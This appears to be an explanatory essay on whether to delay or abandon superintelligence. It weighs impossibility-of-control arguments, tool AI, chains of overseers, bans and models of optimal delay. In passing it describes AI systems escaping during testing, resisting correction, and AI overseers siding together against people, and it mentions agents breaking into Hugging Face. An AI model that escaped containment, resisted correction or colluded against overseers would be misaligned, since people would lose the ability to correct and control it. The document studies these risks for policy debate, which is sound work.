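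Yampolskiy errs in the opposite direction by setting the standard for control too high. He said on The Great Simplification that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it, which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. But control requires only that people can recover from every failure, as they did when AI agents failed badly several times in 2026. Even this lower standard may be out of reach once a system can resist correction.

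He adds a practical point that is harder to answer. Developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable system could escape during the test. The containment therefore has to work before anyone knows how strong it needs to be.

When Hunt put the case for perfect safety to Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, Leike replied that in the real world there is only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops. Hunt asked what would happen if runaway self-improvement came before anyone had a good enough method. According to Scientific American, Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer. If partial control can be good enough but might come too late, that is an argument for delay.

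### Building tools instead

Aguirre wants the world to build a different kind of AI. He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system that is brilliant in only one field, or that is knowledgeable about everything but constantly supervised, can still be what he calls Tool AI. To stop developers from combining all three properties, Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three strictly liable for any harm, and shield the makers of more limited systems from that liability.

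Aguirre's proposal is nominally a long delay, because he allows that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. Yampolskiy also wants narrow tools, including superhuman ones that cure particular diseases, but he makes no allowance for building more powerful systems later.

Giving up AGI does not mean giving up all AI, so developing tool AI is compatible with abandonment and would reduce the benefits lost. Aguirre expects tools to transform medicine, science and education, but nobody has shown what share of AGI's benefits they could deliver.

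A narrow system isn't automatically controllable either. Yampolskiy's example of a safe tool is one that books flights, where a tester can check that the flight doesn't depart after the date the traveller needs to arrive. He contrasts it with a system capable of new science, whose inventions nobody could guarantee to be harmless. But curing a disease takes new science. A drug-discovery tool is tolerable because it produces a molecule, which people can test on cells, animals and volunteers before anyone relies on it. A tool is safe in this sense if people can check its output separately, at their own speed. Some narrow systems would fail that test, including an AI that finds ways to break into computers.

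AI tools are also unlikely to remain tools. Sotala and Yampolskiy give several reasons why owners would turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts. Trading programs already decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Armed forces have been moving from weapons that need a human order towards weapons that a human only supervises. And a dying person might sensibly release a dangerous AI if even a small chance of rescue seemed better than near-certain death. Firm legal limits would have to counter these pressures, which is why Aguirre's plan depends so heavily on liability and caps.

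Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into larger systems. A planning program, a coding program and a general question-answerer might together have all three of his properties even if none does alone, so regulators would have to judge the assembled system as well as its parts. Companies have already gone somewhat beyond the limit he proposes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do many kinds of work and ran for long stretches without supervision.

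### Waiting for more capable overseers

If controlling advanced AI is too hard only for humans with their present abilities, the world could delay building it until people have been enhanced. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, favour this way of ending a halt. Their plan requires a ban on superintelligence while biologists or neuroscientists find ways to make people considerably more intelligent. The enhanced people would then work on the control problem.

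The fastest version would be uploading, which means copying human minds onto computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest uploading a research team and running it much faster than everyone else, to give it time to find a solution. Rudnick takes a mind sped up 10,000 times as an example of a superintelligence. At that speed, the team could do 200 years of work in a little over a week. Yudkowsky said that having 200 years would make him feel relaxed about the problem, but he also asked for unlimited free attempts, which the speedup would not provide.

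Enhancement brings back a smaller version of the original problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an accelerated team could wield tremendous power, so everyone else would have to trust it, though people do have long experience of judging human motives. The two also warn that the research needed for uploading might produce AGI first. Yudkowsky has compared the task to turning a living bird into an airliner, when it is much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747. The survey also includes a possible reply, that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

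Whether or not human enhancement works, the proposal shows that a problem being unsolvable by humans does not lead to abandonment. It leads to a very long delay, with the unusual condition that researchers must be enhanced enough to solve the problem before development resumes.

AIs might also solve the control problem. Yampolskiy says that when he presents his impossibility results, some colleagues accept them and say they will use AI to make AI safe. If control is unsolvable in principle, that will fail too. If the problem is only too hard for humans, the difficulty is knowing whether an AI's solution is genuine. Armstrong proposed a chain of overseers for this purpose, in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the superintelligence.

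Sotala and Yampolskiy think a chain of AIs, each checking a more capable one, may replace one hard problem with several. The first AI must be trustworthy, each must be able to judge one more capable than itself, and a single failure breaks the chain. If a chain had ten links, each independently 99% reliable, it would hold about 90% of the time. A community of AIs that police each other has a similar weakness. It can catch an occasional rogue, but it offers no protection if most members share the same fault and side against people.

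### Coexisting and merging

The remaining alternatives are meant to make the loss of control bearable, not to prevent it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs want and more about whether they obey the law. In rich societies the young could together seize the property of the old, but they don't. If AIs had similar reasons to respect property rights, humanity could retire on a small fraction of the world's wealth.

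Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with a less comfortable comparison, between human workers and horses, which they take from the economist Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had driven the value of a horse's labour below the cost of its feed. An AI could also lawfully take people's property by talking them into a long series of bad bargains. The deeper problem is enforcing the law against AIs far more capable than any human police force. Only other AIs could do that, and they would have to be reliably on people's side, so the proposal depends on solving the problem it was meant to avoid.

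Yampolskiy makes the same point about human society in his interview with The Great Simplification. He says nobody has ever created a reliably safe human, despite centuries of morals, laws and lie detectors. He thinks people live with this because they have roughly equal power, so a group can always restrain one person. He doesn't expect that to work on something a million times more intelligent.

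Merging is an attempt to keep that equality. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers, then put tiny machines inside them, and finally upload themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy rated merging among the more promising proposals for the medium term. But Kurzweil has written that connecting brains directly to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, objects that the biological part of such a hybrid would soon be too small to matter, leaving something hardly different from a pure AI. Such a merger might preserve some human values, but it would be hard to say whether humans had kept control or had agreed to be replaced.

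### Relinquishment from Joy to Yampolskiy

Most of these options were already under discussion in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested in a Wired magazine essay that people might have to give up at least some research on AGI, genetics and nanotechnology. The idea is older than computers. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler called for a war to the death against machines before they could destroy humanity.

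Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields was wrong. He preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", which means banning particular dangerous uses of a technology while allowing general work on it to continue. He thought even this might not be enough for AGI. He doubted that anyone could yet devise a strategy to guarantee safe AGI, and thought the best available course was to foster good values in human society and hope that the machines developed within it would share them.

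Kurzweil accepts the first premise of the abandonment argument, since he thinks intelligence is inherently impossible to control. He can consistently reject the argument's conclusion because he doesn't think losing control has to be a disaster.

Sotala and Yampolskiy put relinquishment last among the proposals for society as a whole, after doing nothing, integrating AGI into society, regulating research and enhancing humans. They report that most writers reject it in its broad form. Some of the proposals they cite do not clearly separate delay from abandonment. Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues, for example, considered a ban on AGI that would be either permanent or in force until someone found a way to reconcile human and robot values. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not viable, because nobody had ever given up a general, multi-purpose technology for good and there was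 no theoretical reason to expect success in future. They did support regulation, because they thought an arms race would be among the worst outcomes.

Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey, now demands a permanent ban. He says it took him almost a decade of research to realise that nobody will control such machines, which explains why he came to think abandonment necessary. But the survey's objection was that abandonment is impossible, and a proof about control does not answer that objection. His answer today is that not doing things is very easy, which is true for one person. He concedes in the same interview that a company that stops alone gets replaced by its rivals, so everyone has to stop at once, under pressure from the United States and China.

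If he is right about control and the survey was right about relinquishment, no response will work, and it makes sense to ask which would take longest to fail. A ban that broke down after 20 years would have amounted to a 20-year delay.

### Which research would have to stop

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have gone further than most in asking what researchers should do if AGI is inherently unsafe. In that case, the purpose of safety research would change from making AGI safe to making it less likely that anyone ever builds it. They divide this work into two challenges. The demarcation challenge comes first and involves distinguishing dangerous research from harmless research. The proliferation challenge is to suppress the dangerous research, which is mostly a political matter of enforcement.

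Where a ban on advanced AI should draw the line depends on what intelligence is. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks a system can solve problems without having motives. If he is right, nearly all AI research could continue as long as nobody gave the systems drives of their own. Active inference is a theory that explains minds as systems for keeping their own bodily states within bounds. Its supporters might conclude that a sophisticated enough version of any such control process could become a superintelligent agent, which would make much ordinary engineering look suspicious. Scientists have not settled which view is right, so whoever writes the ban would have to choose between them.

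A legislator could avoid the theory by using a proxy, and there are three obvious ones:

- *Computing power* is easy to measure, and Aguirre's caps rely on it. But as methods improve, the same capability takes less of it, so the cap would have to keep falling. It would also catch large harmless models, such as a very big weather model.
- *Measured ability* is closer to what matters. Unfortunately someone has to build a system before testing it, and by then the dangerous research has taken place.
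- *The researchers' purpose* would allow early intervention, but people can misdescribe their purposes, and a project with a modest aim can produce a general system by accident.

Abandoning advanced AI would clearly mean not training the next, larger general-purpose agent, while work on a program that reads X-rays could clearly continue. Coding assistants and chip design are much harder to classify, because they are useful but also speed up AI research. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, once proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought such restrictions could work. Brain emulation might have to be banned, although MIRI's way out may depend on it. Even alignment research is a borderline case, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and profitable.

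According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author think that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to define one have failed. The sociologist James Hughes likewise sees no division in AI as clean as the one in biology, where countries gave up germ weapons and kept vaccines.

A ban on AGI is possible even if the boundary between safe and dangerous research is blurred. Countries set speed limits although danger doesn't rise sharply at any particular speed, and they leave a safety margin. A ban could likewise stop research well before it becomes dangerous, though it would also prohibit some harmless work. But road engineers have accident statistics, whereas nobody knows how far away the dangerous region of AI research is, so nobody knows how large the margin should be. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect people to argue case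 by case about whether an approach is benign, helped by general guidelines, rather than find a clean solution. They also warn that stricter rules give people more to gain by evading them.

### If control is only probably unsolvable

Since nobody has proved whether control is possible, a policy has to work reasonably well either way. A prohibition with a release condition seems to do this, because it becomes a delay if someone meets the condition and an abandonment if nobody ever does, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether control is possible. People can also lift a mistaken prohibition later, but they may not be able to undo building a superintelligence they can't control.

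Yampolskiy refuses any release condition because, if control is impossible, every proposed solution is wrong and the condition only creates a chance that a wrong one will pass. Suppose a submitted solution has a 10% chance of being sound, and a review panel approves sound solutions nine times in ten and flawed ones one time in ten. An approved solution is then as likely to be flawed as sound (9% against 9%). If the panel approved flawed solutions only one time in a hundred, an approved solution would have about a 91% chance of being sound. So the more someone doubts that control is possible, the stricter the release condition they should ask for. Only someone who is certain that control is impossible, or who thinks no panel could be strict enough, has a reason to leave the condition out.

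Whether safety research should continue is a separate question, and Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree about it. Hunt argues that if safeguards will always be leaky, work on safer AI mainly encourages companies to build more powerful AI, in the belief that someone will find a solution in time. Yampolskiy told him that such work might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought the increase was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Yampolskiy joked that this still left a chance, according to Scientific American.

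Research on control can increase the risk of catastrophe if it also makes people more likely to build superintelligence. Assume, for simplicity, that catastrophe happens if someone builds a superintelligence and control fails. If the chance of building one is 50% and the chance of control is 1%, the risk is 49.5%. Research that doubles the chance of control to 2% reduces the risk only if it raises the chance of building to no more than about 50.5%. On Yampolskiy's own numbers, a very slight encouragement to the builders would cancel out the benefit. Someone who thinks research could raise the chance of control from 30% to 60% has much less reason to worry, because the chance of building would have to rise from 50% to more than 87.5% before the research did net harm. Hunt's worry about enabling the builders is therefore most serious for people who are already very pessimistic. It also disappears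 if companies will build superintelligence whatever safety researchers do, because any improvement in the chance of control would then reduce the risk.

The objection does not apply to some safety research, because it is useful whether or not control is possible. Work on impossibility is the clearest example. Yampolskiy now spends his time on further proofs, hoping to convince remaining doubters, and Haider wants more people to do this work. Yudkowsky has pointed out that safety research might show that whole classes of AI design are fundamentally unsafe, and Sotala and Yampolskiy add that it is better to learn this before companies have invested heavily in them. Better ways of telling a tool from an agent would help enforce a ban, and would also help if there were no ban. Even in their Nautilus article, Hunt and Yampolskiy write that they would have supported OpenAI if it had stopped developing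 more powerful models and put all its computing power into aligning AIs of limited capability.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think their argument could turn out to be decisive, but they say it should not yet discourage any safety research. They admit that it rests on intuitions that might be mistaken. They ask the field to spend some of its time and money on what people should do if there is no way to make AGI safe, a question it has mostly avoided.

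## Models of how long a delay is worth its cost

Delaying superintelligence for safety research also delays the benefits a safe one would bring. If those include cures for most diseases, some people will die during the delay who could have lived. Economists and philosophers have built models to weigh the risk that waiting removes against the benefits it postpones. The best delay in these models ranges from none to millions of years, largely because they use different assumptions about what is valuable.

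### A worked example

Suppose that only people alive today count, that 0.8% of them die each year, and that a successful superintelligence would end those deaths while a failed one would kill everybody. If we ignore the value of the years people spend waiting, the best delay is the one that gives a person alive today the highest chance of living to see a successful superintelligence.

Suppose also that the risk of failure after a delay of T years is

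p(T) = 0.1 + 0.4e<sup>−0.1T</sup>

so that it starts at 50% and falls towards 10%, quickly at first and then more slowly. A person's chance of reaching a success is the chance of surviving the wait, e<sup>−0.008T</sup>, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well, 1 − p(T).

Each year of waiting reduces the number of people who would benefit by 0.8%, but it also raises the chance of success. The proportional increase is the yearly fall in risk divided by the current chance of success, and waiting is worthwhile as long as this exceeds 0.8%. At the start, the risk is 50% and falling by 4 percentage points a year, so the increase is 0.04 divided by 0.5, or 8%, ten times the loss. After 18 years, the risk is about 17% and falling by only two-thirds of a point a year. Dividing that by 0.83 gives 0.8%, which no longer exceeds the loss, so it is time to build.

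| Delay | People still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 92% | 25% | 69% |
| 18 years | 87% | 17% | 72% |
| 30 years | 79% | 12% | 69% |
| 50 years | 67% | 10% | 60% |

The best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. About four years would be enough if it fell ten times as fast, but if it fell a tenth as fast, waiting would achieve so little that it would be best to build at once.

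### If waiting does not reduce the risk

If the risk stays the same forever because nobody can learn more about control, lives are lost with each year of waiting and nothing is gained. Building today is then better than building later, and the only alternative worth considering is never to build.

Counting the waiting years doesn't change this if the death rate is also constant. People who wait get some years of ordinary life and then the same gamble they could have taken at the start. They should therefore take the gamble now if it is better than ordinary life, and never if it is worse.

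Under this model, a pause with a fixed end date is never the best policy for someone who thinks time cannot help, but abandonment isn't always the best policy either. Someone might believe that control is unsolvable but that an uncontrolled superintelligence has an even chance of treating people well. If they also expected it to let people live for centuries, the best policy would be to build it now. Abandonment is best only if the risk is very high, the benefits are modest, or something other than existing people's lifespans matters.

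### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Hunt and Yampolskiy compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says it is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

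His paper counts only people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building now then increases life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

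Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, the best delay in his model is 9.4 years. If the risk never falls, the best choice in the model is to build at once even when the risk is 95%, and never to build when it is 99%.

These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. If people discount the future by 3% a year, a year of life 50 years from now is worth less than a quarter of a present one. At that rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life, and the highest risk at which building now is better than never building drops from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also considers that life after success might be twice as good, and that people may value extra years less the more they already have.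 The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. Each column adds an assumption to those in the column before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now | Never build | Build now | Build now |
| 1% | Build now | 29 years | Build now | 4.4 years |
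| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. This fairly summarizes the bottom two rows, where the answer hardly depends on how people value their lives. In the top two rows, the same change in values can turn "build now" into "never" or into a delay of decades. The recommended delay is therefore fairly stable if research on control is going well, but very unstable if it isn't, which is when people most need the advice. Even where the delays are stable, the remaining risks can be large. With the last column's assumptions and a 10% yearly fall, the launch still carries about a one in five chance of extinction.

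The model also assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which Bostrom derives from an average of 40 remaining years of life. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to just under 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rates differ because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. The lower rate is more accurate for a delay of 10 or 20 years, and using it in Bostrom's formula lengthens his 9.4-year delay to about 19 years. A constant 0.8% is too low in the long run, however, because it would give the average person another 125 years of ordinary life. A model in which people age would probably give a delay between 9.4 and 19 years.

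### Pausing before AGI or after

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. He expects a burst of safety progress once they have the real system, because they can test it and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The risk would fall by nearly half in the first 16 months.

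With numbers like these, the best policy in Bostrom's model is to reach AGI quickly and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause ranges from under four months to about four years across his eight scenarios. If AGI were five years away and safety research were reducing the risk by only 5% a year until then, he finds it would be better to have AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 16 months before deploying it. This is an argument against a long pause today.

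The advice depends on the model's assumption that an AGI can cause a catastrophe only when people deploy it, so they can study it in complete safety for as long as they like. Many supporters of delay would reject this assumption. If a system could escape during testing, as Yampolskiy fears, reaching AGI quickly would bring forward the danger as well as the research.

In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarised Bostrom's paper under the heading that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He also noted that pausing might make sense near the end. Bostrom is more cautious, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

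### Money and extra years of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the paper's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. This ratio rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

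How long people should keep using a risky AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. At a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should continue for 40 years if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility). They would end up 55 times richer, having accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If money can improve life only up to a limit, they should stop after 4.5 years in Jones's middle case, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

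In a second model, all the extinction risk comes when people first adopt the AI. With the same ceiling on well-being, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for unlimited wealth. But if the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain from longer lives does not shrink as people get richer.

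The strongest reason for existing people to hurry is the prospect of much longer lives. On most of Jones's assumptions, people who expect advanced AI mainly to make them richer should accept a risk of only a few per cent, while those who expect it to cure ageing have reason to accept far more.

Jones points out that his limits apply once safety investment can no longer lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay until then. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had affected his table of optimal pauses, and that with the corrected code, pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

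Spending can also reduce the risk without any delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. In an early draft, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

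### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion about delay more than 20 years earlier, when he counted everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that the stars in our galactic supercluster could support about 10<sup>23</sup> people, so each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Including simulated minds raises the paper's estimate to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

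Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If a civilisation could last for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 10 million years, and Bostrom's own figure is higher.

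The two papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. Bostrom already noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must balance safety against speed. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he says he would not argue that only existing people matter, or that this is the view he would endorse all things considered.

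On the view that counts everyone, the main drawback of waiting is instead the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to build is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of this background risk. The worked example gives much the same rule if m stands for the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1% a year and a successful superintelligence would end it, the best delay would be about 38 years instead of 18.

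Jones has a result that seems to point the other way. If AI does not reduce the death rate, giving more weight to the future makes his model more cautious. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because he brings the discount rate close to zero and a lower death rate reduces it further. The future with AI then counts about 11 times as much as the future without it. In Jones's simpler example, where a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the limit is 50%.

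Both figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, but future generations don't face that choice. If people build a safe superintelligence after a 50-year delay, those born afterward still get the longer lives, so concern for them is a reason to wait if waiting makes success more likely.

### Probabilities nobody can estimate

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and the numbers in the worked example have no better basis. Nobody knows the present risk, and even less is known about how fast research reduces it. Experts can estimate the present risk, but the rate of reduction matters just as much, and there are no past superintelligences from which to measure it.

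The models can still be used to compare the harm from different mistakes. Suppose a planner delays for 18 years, expecting the risk to fall as it does in the worked example, but it falls only a tenth as fast. A person alive today then has a 49% chance of living to see a success, compared with 50% if the planner had built at once. If the planner instead builds at once when research would have gone as well as in the example, the chance is 50% rather than 72%. Waiting therefore looks like the safer choice if the planner is unsure how fast the risk will fall, though this depends on the low death rate. At Bostrom's 2.5%, the mistaken delay would reduce the chance from 50% to about 36%.

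A planner would also learn during the 18 years whether research was progressing, and could change course. Bostrom models this by adding safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. In one scenario, testing postpones the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years at a slightly higher risk. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

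### Other dangers that AI might reduce

Advanced AI might help prevent wars or counter engineered diseases. A long delay leaves the world exposed to these dangers and to the misuse of weaker AI systems that already exist. Bostrom thinks that if the death rate changes sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall, which would be a reason to keep a late pause short.

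In the version of the worked example that counts future generations, raising the background risk of extinction from 0.1% to 1% a year reduces the best delay from 38 years to about 16. So other dangers can shorten the best delay considerably, but only if they are severe and superintelligence would remove them. A war or pandemic that killed millions without threatening the species would matter much less on this view. There is also a risk of counting a danger twice, since competition to build advanced AI could cause some of the conflicts that AI is supposed to prevent.

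### People who would die waiting

In the worked example, about 13% of the people now alive, or roughly a billion, die during the 18-year delay. Building immediately would expose everyone to a 50% risk of death, so the delay is better on average, but not for everyone. For someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for an 80-year-old, the best delay is about three years.

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor would generally benefit from an earlier launch. Many ethical views give extra weight to the worst-off and so favor a shorter delay. One reply is that a person who has had 70 good years has already had a full life, and that the young should not risk theirs to extend it. Bostrom rejects this partly because old people seem to disagree. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining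 year for excellent health.

Medical progress would weaken the objection to delay on behalf of people who are dying. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, a 50-year delay would do less harm than a ten-year delay would now. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, although his conclusion depends heavily on it. This possibility also makes Aguirre's proposal more attractive, because narrow AI tools that slowed ageing would save lives and reduce the harm of waiting for a safe superintelligence.

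### Consent to the gamble

The surgery analogy leaves out an important feature of surgery, the patient's consent. A superintelligence would have one launch date for everybody, including people who wanted no part in it. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. A launch can raise expected life-years even for people who would refuse the gamble if asked.

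People who want the technology could answer that nobody asked for their consent to a delay either. No policy will have everyone's consent, so lack of consent can't by itself decide between building and waiting. The models treat deaths from old age during a delay the same as deaths from a failed launch, but many people think there is an important difference. Old age already threatened the people who would die of it, while a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades.

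They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Unlike extinction, though, the death of 10% would leave survivors who could rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree with treating the two as equal, and that their view could justify more caution.

People would disagree about the risk even if they considered only their own interests. Jones points out that those with little money have more to gain from rapid growth and should be more willing than the rich to take risks for it. A vote might show whether most people wanted to take the risk, but the majority would still be imposing it on everyone else.

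### Keeping the option to build later

Waiting leaves people free to build later, a benefit economists call option value. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying adoption of a new technology can be best when its harm is partly irreversible.

Delay can be valuable because it lets people learn the risk before deciding whether to build. Suppose people have 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would double that to 80, while a failure would leave them none. The risk of failure is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, and research will reveal which. Building now gives an average of 40 years, the same as never building. If people wait for the research, they build when the risk is 10%, for an average of 72 years, and don't build when it is 90%, keeping their 40. The overall average is 56, so the information is worth 16 years to each person, minus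 whatever they lose by waiting for it.

If success would instead give people 1,400 years, the same information is worth nothing. Even with a 90% risk, building gives an average of 140 years, so people who cared only about their own life expectancy would build regardless of what they learned. Information has option value only if bad news would lead people to act differently. This is one reason Bostrom's model, which assumes enormous benefits, supports waiting less than many people expect.

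The option to decide later is also worth less if it can be lost, either because a rival goes ahead or because a ban is never lifted. Bostrom thinks the risk of a permanent halt is greatest under a tightly enforced global prohibition, because development could not continue anywhere. He thinks it is smallest when a leading company chooses to use up its lead, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up.

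Bostrom also describes how a temporary delay could become permanent without anyone intending it. The people in charge are usually neither old nor ill, so they do best by waiting a few decades. By then, a new generation has replaced them and has the same reasons to wait a few decades more.

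## What those who call for delay believe and ask for

Almost everyone who publicly calls for delay believes that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, though very few claim that nobody ever will. Many also have reasons that would still apply if the control problem were solved, such as concerns about jobs, democracy or people misusing AI. Their demands differ more than their beliefs, ranging from a wait of a few weeks to a permanent ban.

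### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The best-known early appeal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, partly because not even the creators of such systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. They evidently thought this could change, because they wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules.

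The signatories also had worries that a way to control AI would not have answered. They asked whether machines should flood public debate with propaganda and take over every job, including the fulfilling ones, and they objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions.

The new rules would require systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote supports this phrase with a principle from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose an unreasonable safety risk, but that is a much lower standard. Heart surgery with a 5% chance of death may be a reasonable risk for a very ill patient, but it is not safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter therefore leaves it unclear how well systems would have to be controlled.

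*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the Future of Life Institute did not want to stop AI research in general or take existing products off the market. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused in response.

The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, is much shorter, and its demand is broader. The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that lasts until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), early signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The institute has since counted about 134,000 signatures.

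The word "will" makes the scientific condition stricter. Proof that people *can* control a superintelligence would not be enough, because experts would also have to expect its builders to use the control method properly. Under the second condition, the prohibition would remain until the public wanted a superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that one would be safe.

People can therefore sign without being pessimistic about control. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists concerns ranging from economic displacement to human extinction. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory gives a fairness argument for signing, which is that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

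### Campaign groups and the Yudkowsky–Soares book

PauseAI, the group Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Like the 2025 statement, its proposal sets both a technical condition and a political one.

ControlAI, a London campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, calls for at least 20 years without superintelligence. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Miotti and his co-authors propose using that time to build stable institutions and a proper science of intelligence. They expect people to develop powerful AI afterwards, so the plan is a delay rather than a permanent ban.

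In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Their prediction leaves room for a future science that could make control possible, but they demand a worldwide halt because they think that science is a very long way off.

The protest group Stop AI goes further and demands a permanent ban on AGI. Its members argue that nobody can prove that a system more intelligent than people would stay safe forever. This argument supports a permanent ban only if anything less than proof is unacceptable.

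### The Sanders–Casar bill

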